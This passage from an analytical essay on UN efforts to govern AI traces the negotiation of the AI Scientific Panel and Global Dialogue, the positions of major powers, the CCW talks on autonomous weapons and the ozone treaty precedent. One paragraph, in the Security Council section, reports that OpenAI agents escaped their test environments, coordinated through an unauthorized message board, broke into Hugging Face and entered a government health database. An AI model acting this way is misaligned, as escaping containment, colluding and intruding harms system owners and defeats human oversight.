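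Other provisions were weakened and then strengthened again. The zero draft required candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest. The second revision only encouraged disclosure, but the third required it again. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the third revision also let the Panel set up working groups and brief the Assembly twice a year instead of once.

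The biggest changes concerned what governments would eventually agree on together.

| Draft | Joint result on AI governance | Who chooses the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | None beyond a co-chairs' summary | The Secretary-General appoints 20, and the Assembly elects 40 advisers |
| First revision, 15 May | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt | An appointment committee, half of it nominated by states |
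| Second revision, 4 June | A chapter in the review of the Compact | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Third revision, 24 June | A separate Assembly resolution | The same |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | A negotiated declaration | The same |
| Adopted text, 26 August | Consultations on "common understandings" | The same |

The change from June to August suggests that governments weakened the Dialogue, although the last row looks stronger than the first because the zero draft did not provide for any agreed result. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), from CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, describes the change to "common understandings" as the most significant between the fourth revision and the adopted text.

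None of these results would have been legally binding. Governments disagreed about whether to negotiate soft law on AI governance at all.

### Who asked for the changes

The Group of 77 and China probably played a large part in removing the expert appointment committee from the draft. Five days before the zero draft appeared, the bloc said in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) that it "strongly rejects" a selection committee for the experts. The first revision included an appointment committee anyway, and the second dropped it.

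The bloc also wanted a plenary of government representatives above the scientists, as in the IPCC. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a partial version in the first revision, a Plenary on AI that would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work. It was also gone by June. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence over the Panel, according to Oweke, so they are the most likely source of that deletion. Each side seems to have removed the mechanism it distrusted, which left the Secretary-General's list and a vote in the Assembly.

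In February the G77 had also asked for a panel that could commission studies, particularly on gaps in knowledge about developing countries, and publish quarterly research digests, but both requests were dropped. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organization Global Partners Digital, reports that the G77 and China said during talks in June that they could not support the second revision. They wanted arrangements that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws.

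Business groups got several things they had asked for. The ICC wanted the text to make clear that the Panel would do no new research and would collate findings from bodies such as the OECD. It also wanted the reference to model biases removed. CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, proposed that the assessments build "on existing research". The adopted text confines the Panel to existing research and does not mention model biases. This may be a coincidence, because a panel without its own budget could not have paid for much research.

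It is much less clear who objected to a negotiated text. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent the fourth revision to every UN mission under a silence procedure, meaning it would pass unless a government objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. They called it the "final draft", but the Assembly adopted a different text, so at least one government presumably objected. The adopted text replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" and dropped the word "declaration". CADE calls the earlier plan for a resolution contentious but does not name the governments on either side.

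The G77 as a bloc probably did not oppose a negotiated text. It had asked for the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks, and when the Assembly adopted the resolution, the G77 listed "a clear outcome for the dialogue" among the things it had sought. The United States is a more likely opponent, given what its officials said the following month, but that is only a guess. Some organizations had reasons to dislike a negotiated text that were unrelated to avoiding rules. The ICC thought diplomats would spend the Dialogue arguing over wording, and Global Partners Digital warned against purely state-negotiated outcomes because it feared governments would shut everyone else out.

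The G77, the largest bloc in the talks, asked for stronger soft law. It wanted governments to have a separate track in the Dialogue for discussing regulation, setting standards and making "voluntary commitments". Its published statements from 2025 do not ask for a treaty.

### The United States

The United States let resolution 79/325, on AI, pass without asking for a vote. At the same day's meeting, according to the UN's summary, the American delegate demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1. The United States was willing to vote alone, so American officials apparently found the AI resolution tolerable or not worth opposing.

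A month later, at the Security Council, US officials rejected global governance of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this a sharp break with earlier policy. The first Trump administration had endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found an international partnership on AI, and the Biden administration had led a General Assembly resolution on AI.

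In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts for the Panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, AP reported. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member of the Panel. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the Panel went far beyond what the UN was entitled or equipped to do. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, which included two Americans.

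At the General Assembly that September, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

The American government has more to lose from binding limits than any other. According to the Panel's report, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. But the Panel and the Dialogue set no limits. If a harmless forum is useful to a government that opposes rules, the United States should have welcomed them, much as Dimitrov says it promoted a forum on forests in 2000.

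One explanation is that American officials don't expect a weak body to stay weak. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Another is that the forum would earn the administration little credit at home, since Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey had no clear preference between national and international rules.

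The administration also has its own forum, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to its nonbinding declaration. At a summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring AI-led growth. So the United States uses soft law on AI in settings where it chooses the partners and the subject. It has not boycotted the UN entirely, since a White House adviser spoke at the first Dialogue in July 2026.

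### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China voted for the Panel and supports a central role for the UN. Most of the Assembly's members are developing countries, and China often negotiates alongside them. An AI process in the Assembly gives China an audience that the United States has largely given up, without requiring China to accept inspections of its laboratories.

States may also gain more specific benefits. In April 2026 the G77 and China asked for the Dialogue to consider how "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual term for sanctions, affect developing countries' ability to benefit from AI. China has long objected to American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips, and a UN meeting is a good place to win sympathy for its objection.

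China has also been building a separate body. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies later that year. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with Shanghai as the tentative headquarters. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deepening cooperation on innovation between countries. Tanner and colleagues think China aims to build an alternative set of institutions for AI governance.

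It is odd for China, a champion of the UN, to set up an alternative to it. The new organization could complement the UN by providing the training and technology that the Assembly did not fund. It could also let China provide them on its own terms and get the credit. Either way, the organization's stated purpose does not include restraining developers, so it is weak evidence that China wants binding rules on advanced AI risks.

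China's preferences are harder to establish than America's because on the Panel and the Dialogue it spoke largely through joint statements with the G77. Those statements reflect what some 130 governments could agree to say, so they do not show what China argued for inside the group or what it would have accepted if the United States had been willing to negotiate.

### Russia's resolution of November 2026

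On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft endorses the UN as a convener of talks on civilian AI and development and covers support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Алешин (2026), reporting for the Russian state news service Vesti in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, adds that the draft's sponsors want wider access for developing countries and think that a few states or companies should not have a monopoly on AI.

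Most governments had already endorsed nearly everything in Russia's text, and its opponents objected mainly to how Russia had handled the process. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the text went back on an earlier commitment and was an attempt to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote showed a lack of consensus. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against it.

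Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate any existing process. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), deputy ambassador Dmitry Chumakov accused Western countries of finding pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology. The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

The Panel won 117 votes in February, but a text supporting it won only 79 in November. European governments voted in favour the first time and against the second. Their opinion of the Panel had probably not changed much, but they were already reluctant to follow Russia because of the war in Ukraine. Votes on Assembly texts reflect support for the sponsor as well as the contents, so the 57 votes against don't necessarily show opposition to AI governance, nor do the 79 in favour necessarily show demand for rules.

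Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the two bodies' existing mandates from the Assembly. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

Russia risked little by sponsoring the draft. The country has no frontier AI company that a rule could restrain, and the draft did not cover military uses. Sponsorship let Russia side with developing countries on a popular subject and put Western governments in the position of voting against the draft.

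### Governments that put access first

The organizers of the July Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before it began. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means developing the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use AI and build its own.

The speeches in September had the same emphasis. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed the Dialogue and a proposed fund, and linked AI to the cobalt it mines. South Africa wanted Africa to help set the rules, and also brought up its minerals. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models to suit its goals.

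Several speakers were wary of safety measures. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

The worry has a practical basis. If an international rule required every developer of a powerful model to pass expensive tests and guard the model against theft, large American and Chinese companies could afford to comply, but a new developer in Lagos or Karachi might not. The rule might also stop companies from releasing models for anyone to download and adapt, which is the cheapest way for a poor country to get one. Limits that took effect before other countries caught up would preserve the leading countries' advantage. A well-designed rule could exempt small developers,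 but governments that had no part in writing it cannot be sure it would.

The G77 wanted a panel with more functions, a dialogue that produced results and a global fund, which does not amount to a preference for weak processes. Its members would gain from firm duties on rich countries to share technology and money, but they are less keen on duties that might restrict what they can build or buy. In April 2026 the bloc asked what had become of the travel support mentioned in resolution 79/325, and whether the Dialogue would have interpreters. These questions suggest that its members expected something from the meeting.

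The bloc's members also disagree about regulation. Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, said it would be "an unforgivable historical omission" not to regulate AI and the big technology companies, and accused the companies of bypassing the UN. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted every state to have the chance to shape the rules. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and his government had joined Pax Silica in June.

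### Governments that asked for binding rules

At the close of the general debate in September 2026, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 of the 194 delegations had spoken about AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. More delegations had raised AI than climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). A few made requests that do not fit the idea that states prefer weak processes.

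President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye said a common international legal framework for AI was long overdue and urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention. He was calling for legal obligations, though Jahangir and Hendrix's summary of the speech does not describe them.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, wanted governments to explore "all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention sets general aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later protocols, so it can start out quite weak. Balakrishnan also suggested that the world might need an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He named three dangers: losing control of autonomous systems, their use to make weapons of mass destruction, and political and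 economic disruption. He called for rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems may do. He thought it was too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake.

On 21 September Finland and Norway launched a joint declaration, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (the most capable models). Its signatories ask for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and work on a possible international institution. The Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support at the launch. Garekar lists the signatories as over 20 countries, including Singapore, and the European Union, and describes the declaration as a demand for binding government oversight in place of self-regulation by companies. Jahangir and Hendrix, in a shorter description, mention only that governments would explore an institution,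 which is a lighter commitment. The declaration is itself soft law, so signing it did not oblige anyone to accept oversight.

Most of the burden of a binding rule would fall on others. If the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, the signatories have only part of the remaining tenth. The United States was rejecting global governance the same week, and neither account names China as a supporter. Finland, Norway and Singapore have no company competing with the leading American and Chinese laboratories, so for them a binding rule would mean a safer world with little sacrifice. The eight states without developers in the earlier ten-state example were in the same position.

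They would still face some drawbacks. Tests could delay their companies' access to new models, an international institution would need a budget, and inspectors might want to visit the data centres in all three countries. The three governments could also annoy the American government, which each of them relies on in other matters.

The European Union has more at stake. The French company Mistral develops large models, and President Emmanuel Macron told the Assembly that France intends to take part in the frontier AI race. The Union has already imposed duties on AI companies through its AI Act, which shows some willingness to accept the burdens of regulation. An international agreement, however, would also burden its competitors and might improve its position. Tanner and colleagues report that the Union recently postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. Those requirements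 mostly cover sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than frontier models, but the delay suggests that the Union's support for strict rules is limited.

Governments give up little by supporting rules that bind others, but their support still counts against the thesis that member states prefer weak processes. Governments without frontier companies are the great majority of the UN's members, and if they expect to gain from binding rules, they have no reason to prefer weak ones. The declaration does not show how many would still sign if the text required them to pay for inspectors or to stop buying models that had failed a test.

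### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its presidency of the Security Council that month to call a ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including a loss of human control.

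Recent incidents involving OpenAI agents had made the subject hard to avoid. In July a large group of them had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

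France argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses in cyber operations, biology and chemistry, and that the Security Council is responsible for such threats. This matters because the Council, unlike the General Assembly, can impose legal duties on all UN members. But any of its five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, can veto a resolution.

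Kratsios gave his warning about drifting towards global governance and Dar made his remark about gatekeeping at this meeting. China's ambassador took the opposite position to Kratsios on the UN's role. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also spoke. The meeting was a briefing, not a negotiation over a resolution, so no government had to accept or refuse a duty.

France could therefore warn about the risks without committing itself to anything, and a sceptic might call the session symbolic. But it made the American and Chinese governments publicly state their positions on the most serious risks, which the Dialogue's broad agenda had not required.

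### The four tests applied to the Panel and the Dialogue

The evidence on who proposed the two bodies mostly suggests that they were not meant to divert attention from binding rules. The Secretary-General's independent advisers came up with the idea, and two diplomats from middle-sized countries drafted the details. The most outspoken opponent of international rules voted against the Panel's members. Governments were also not negotiating a UN treaty on civilian AI in 2024 or 2025 that a weak forum could have displaced.

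The cuts are more suspicious. A declaration would have had no legal force, so replacing it with "common understandings" did not spare governments any legal duty. Whoever insisted on the change wanted to avoid a political commitment, or at least a long negotiation over one. The government or governments responsible remain unknown, so their objection cannot be compared with what they did elsewhere. Where the states probably behind a cut are known, they were fighting over who would choose and supervise the experts. The G77, for example, wanted member states to elect the bureau that would lead the Panel. A government might insist on that to control the Panel or to be able to trust it.

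Whether governments rejected a realistic stronger option depends on what counts as stronger. In the summer of 2025 they could have chosen an Assembly resolution or a declaration on AI governance, but they ended up with something weaker than either. They had no binding duties to reject, because none of the successive drafts contained any. Türkiye and Singapore raised the idea of a convention a year after the Assembly had settled the mandates, so their proposals are not evidence of what governments were avoiding in 2025.

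The Panel's later conduct suggests that it is more than a symbol. The resolution had left it unclear whether the Panel could respond to new dangers between its yearly reports, but as the Assembly opened in September 2026, the Panel published a thematic brief on AI agents that described the attack on Hugging Face, which had happened about two months earlier. The Panel's co-chairs have been more cautious about policy. In July they declined to make recommendations, arguing that these would politicize the evidence, although their "non-prescriptive" mandate gave them little choice.

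Governments' behaviour is less encouraging, particularly over money. The G77 asked about travel support in April, and Zambia was still complaining about a lack of resources in November. Rich countries that valued poor countries' participation could have paid for it cheaply. Some may have done so without publicity, and the UN's wider shortage of funds makes the lack of support harder to interpret.

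There is little sign so far that governments use the Dialogue as an excuse to avoid a treaty. None of the eleven statements that Jahangir and Hendrix summarize cites it as a reason to do without one. But the Dialogue had met only once by then, and calls for a convention were new. Any such use will be easier to observe around the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when its co-chairs must consult governments on the common understandings. Governments that signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration could propose testing before release as one of these understandings, and any government opposed to it would have to object while a stronger text was available.

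## Thirteen years of UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have made governments accept or refuse a mandate for a treaty, which no UN negotiation on civilian AI has yet done. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person intervening. As military technology, they fall outside the remit of the Panel and the Dialogue. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss them. In November 2026, most of the governments taking part wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but a few refused.

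### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the CCW as a framework convention, adopted in 1980, with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. In 1995, CCW members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them. By May 2026, 111 states had joined that protocol.

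CCW meetings decide by consensus, so one member can block a proposal that the other 127 support. As with IPCC summaries, this moves the wording towards the position of whichever government wants least. Governments that want more can also block a weak text, but that leaves them with no text, which an opponent of rules can accept.

Members of the CCW can make binding law and have done so, whereas the bodies that Dimitrov calls empty have mandates that rule out making policy. The talks on autonomous weapons have stayed weak because of how members take decisions.

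### From discussion to "an instrument"

After three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, CCW members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, the law on how wars are fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles were not legally binding and mostly restated states' existing obligations.

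The experts' session that August ended at 3:08 a.m. Acheson, who followed it for a women's peace organization, found the report disappointing and the plan for two more years of discussion unambitious.

| Year of mandate | What members asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "Discuss the questions" |
| 2019 | Continue discussions, then perhaps develop "aspects" of a framework |
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
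| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts' task slowly shifted from discussing questions to drafting a document, but members never gave them a mandate to negotiate. The 2021 wording (United Nations, 2022) already used "elaborate", the verb members settled on five years later. The 2023 mandate added that the experts should not prejudge the nature of the instrument (United Nations, 2025). Members could therefore spend three years drafting without deciding whether the result would be binding.

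The group could lose most of a year's work in a single session. After the 2021 mandate, the Brazilian ambassador chairing the group circulated draft conclusions that included prohibitions and detailed limits. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, nearly every state worked constructively on the draft for four days, but it fell apart on the last day because of Russian objections.

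The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch took over as chair for the 2023 mandate. He wrote a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments, and the group worked on it over 30 days of formal meetings. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Diplomats often use this condition to make concessions that won't bind them if the rest of the deal fails, but it also lets a government accept a paragraph for two years and reject it on the final day.

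### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In late 2025 the Assembly asked CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 164 states voted for the text and six voted against: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Seven abstained, including China. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a call to move on to negotiations.

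These votes isolated the opponents but sent the subject back to the forum where they had a veto. The Assembly can also adopt a treaty itself. In 2013, after three states blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But there was no finished text on autonomous weapons for the Assembly to vote on.

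UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, In den Bosch said in March that governments would realistically miss it. AP describes 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, which governments also missed.

### The deletions of September 2026

The experts finished their report on 4 September. *The Washington Post* later reconstructed the last day from documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) summarizes the Post's account for the Chinese state news agency. According to that account, American and Russian diplomats, with about ten lawyers on each side, met behind closed doors after observers had left. They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets chosen by AI, and they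 worked too fast for small delegations to follow.

Austria's delegate gave a similar account a week later without naming anyone. The delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations, according to an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons had provisions similar to some that the American diplomats helped remove, so accepting them internationally would not have changed American practice much at the time. But President Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, and the new version was still unpublished in late September. American officials may have wanted to avoid endorsing provisions that they were about to drop from the directive.

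### The review conference of November 2026

CCW members hold a review conference about every five years, and the one that opened on 16 November 2026 had to decide what the experts would do next. It began with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they endorsed the experts' elements and considered several plans for the next mandate. The terms below come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference's final document and working papers.

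| | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by seven states | Protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | Protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

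The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed up to the end of the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but gives details that the final document leaves out. On Friday afternoon delegates were considering a "framework protocol". Supporters of a treaty then repeatedly accepted weaker wording, first an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and then one with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the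 draft on the screen still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

The experts must now write an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. Their 2028 report must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts next meet in March 2027. They will adopt their report by consensus, so any member can block that recommendation.

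Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. This is truer of Russia than of the United States, which had asked for a process that would last until 2031 and could not produce a binding result. The adopted mandate is shorter and could still lead to a protocol.

Nobody voted in November, so there is no exact count of the treaty's supporters. Fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, had called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, and the Red Cross counted more than 70 in favour of negotiating a legal instrument, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Guardian*. *The Guardian* later reported that more than 100 were pushing for a new law. The 163 votes in October don't reliably show how many governments support a treaty, because they were for negotiations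 on an instrument that might not be binding. The final document names no objectors, but journalists and campaigners reported Russia's refusal, and the United States put its opposition to a binding text in writing.

### What an opponent gains by staying

A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. They resisted even a mandate to negotiate one, which suggests they expected a protocol to affect them anyway. It could make their weapons harder to sell or embarrass allies that fight alongside them.

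By attending, Russia can block a consensus that the other members could reach if it walked out. It can also shape the definitions and principles that any later treaty is likely to borrow, while appearing cooperative. At the September meeting, the Russian delegate welcomed the experts' report and promised constructive work on a new mandate, but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The delegate was also more open about strategy than most of the other states that Rowan calls fragmenters, saying that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions" and that taking the subject anywhere else would be counterproductive.

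Russia's objection to other forums makes sense as bargaining, because a treaty's supporters can get more inside the CCW when they have a better alternative outside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak mandate is worth 2 to the supporters and 1 to their opponent, and that no mandate is worth 0 to both. The opponent would lose 5 from a treaty, so it blocks one and offers the weak mandate, which the supporters accept. They would still accept if they could make their own treaty elsewhere but it was worth only 1 to them. If it was worth 4, they would leave. An opponent that expected to lose 1 from the outside treaty, perhaps through public criticism, would then do better to make a real concession, as long as it lost less than 1 by doing so.

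Staying is also cheap. The estimated cost of a ten-day session of the experts is $348,700, shared among the members.

### What the talks produced

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the November result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There is evidence for her view. Governments that could not agree in 2014 on what an autonomous weapon was now have a common description of one. They also agree that people must keep such weapons under responsible command, limit the targets, duration and area of an attack, and be able to shut the weapons down where feasible, and that users should guard against biased data and trusting the machine too readily.

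Support for negotiations grew as the rolling text improved. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 states called it a sufficient basis for negotiating in September 2025, and that more than 70 did a year later. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, judged the August 2026 draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for a treaty.

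However, the experts agreed mostly on uncontroversial points. The ICRC later pointed out that they had confirmed general principles of existing law but failed to agree on prohibitions. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but did not make it into the final report. Thirteen years of talks narrowed the disagreement over what these weapons are far more than the disagreement over whether to ban any of them.

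Some governments prefer consensus for reasons other than delay. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons with no human involvement, and that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones. It wanted every country with the technology to take part. Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a protocol that these neighbours declined to join would restrain Japan but not them.

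### Leaving the forum, as with landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have twice gone outside the CCW to write a stricter treaty. In 1996 its members agreed only to tighten their restrictions on landmines. Canada then invited governments to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, and they signed one in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States had asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and did not sign when the others refused. Ten years later Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after a CCW review conference failed to start negotiations on them. States adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

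Each treaty took less than two years, compared with thirteen so far for the autonomous weapons talks, partly because the governments involved had already decided they wanted a ban. But China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have joined neither. In 2011 the United States and other large producers tried to negotiate a weaker protocol on cluster munitions in the CCW, and supporters of the Dublin treaty blocked it. Once a strong treaty exists, its supporters can use the consensus rule to block weaker rules, just as other states can use it to block stronger ones.

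The landmine ban had some influence on states outside it. In 2014 the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines except in Korea, but ten years later it was sending them to Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because they felt threatened by Russia, which had never joined it.

A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include the prohibitions that were dropped in Geneva, and negotiators could start from the experts' text. It would probably put less pressure on states that stayed out than the landmine ban did, because the use of autonomous weapons is harder to prove. A mine is recognizable, and a journalist can photograph the person it injured, but whether a drone chose its own target may depend on a software setting that nobody outside the army using it can check. Without the main military powers, the treaty would leave the largest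 arsenals unrestricted. It would still bind the states that joined, which the CCW talks have not done in thirteen years.

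## Whether weak agreements grow into binding ones

Defenders of weak processes have better examples than the talks on autonomous weapons. Governments signed environmental conventions in 1979 and 1985 that set no limits on pollution, and within six years of each signing many of them had accepted binding cuts. The defenders argue that governments rarely accept binding duties at first because they disagree about the facts, distrust each other and have no organization to check compliance. A weak agreement lets them collect shared data and get used to reporting, which makes a limit easier to accept later.

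*Beyond Pledge and Review*, an article on the Paris climate agreement, describes a similar argument, that flexible commitments encourage willing governments to go first and repeated reviews raise everyone's ambition. On this view, governments learn from each other's experience, and people at home press them to do more. The article says assessments of the Paris system are mixed.

If the argument is right, it is too early to complain that the UN's AI bodies have no powers. But the conventions and the later cuts may both have happened because important governments came to want them, in which case starting with a weak agreement may have contributed little.

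### Ozone: from Vienna to Montreal

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In later talks, it joined Canada and the Nordic countries in proposing a wider ban on sprays, while the European Community proposed a cap on production capacity. Each side's proposal would require little change from its own industry, because American companies had already stopped making most CFC sprays and European factories had spare capacity.

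Governments signed the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985 without any limits on CFCs. *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, requires members to cooperate on research, including research into substitutes, share data and report on what they do. They must control activities only "should it be found" that these have or are likely to have adverse effects, and only as far as their means allow.

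But the convention did provide for stronger rules. Its members could adopt protocols. If they failed to reach consensus on amending a protocol, they could do so by a two-thirds vote, although the amendment would bind only the states that accepted it. At Vienna, governments also asked UNEP, the UN's environment programme, to restart talks on CFCs, with the aim of adopting a protocol in 1987.

Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. The news caused alarm, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were responsible. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, in *Intergovernmental Institutions*, note that the ozone talks succeeded before scientists had fully resolved the uncertainty, and cite this as evidence of how much UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, contributed.

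The chemical industry changed its position too. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. An environmental group had also sued the US government to make it regulate CFCs further, and American companies preferred international limits, which would also cover their European competitors, to rules that applied only in the US.

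The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans of cutting CFCs, mostly from fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs even if no other country took part. In the ten-state example based on Barrett's model, a state that restrained itself gave up 3.5 to gain 1. For the United States, cutting CFCs was more like giving up 0.1 to gain 1, so it had no temptation to free-ride.

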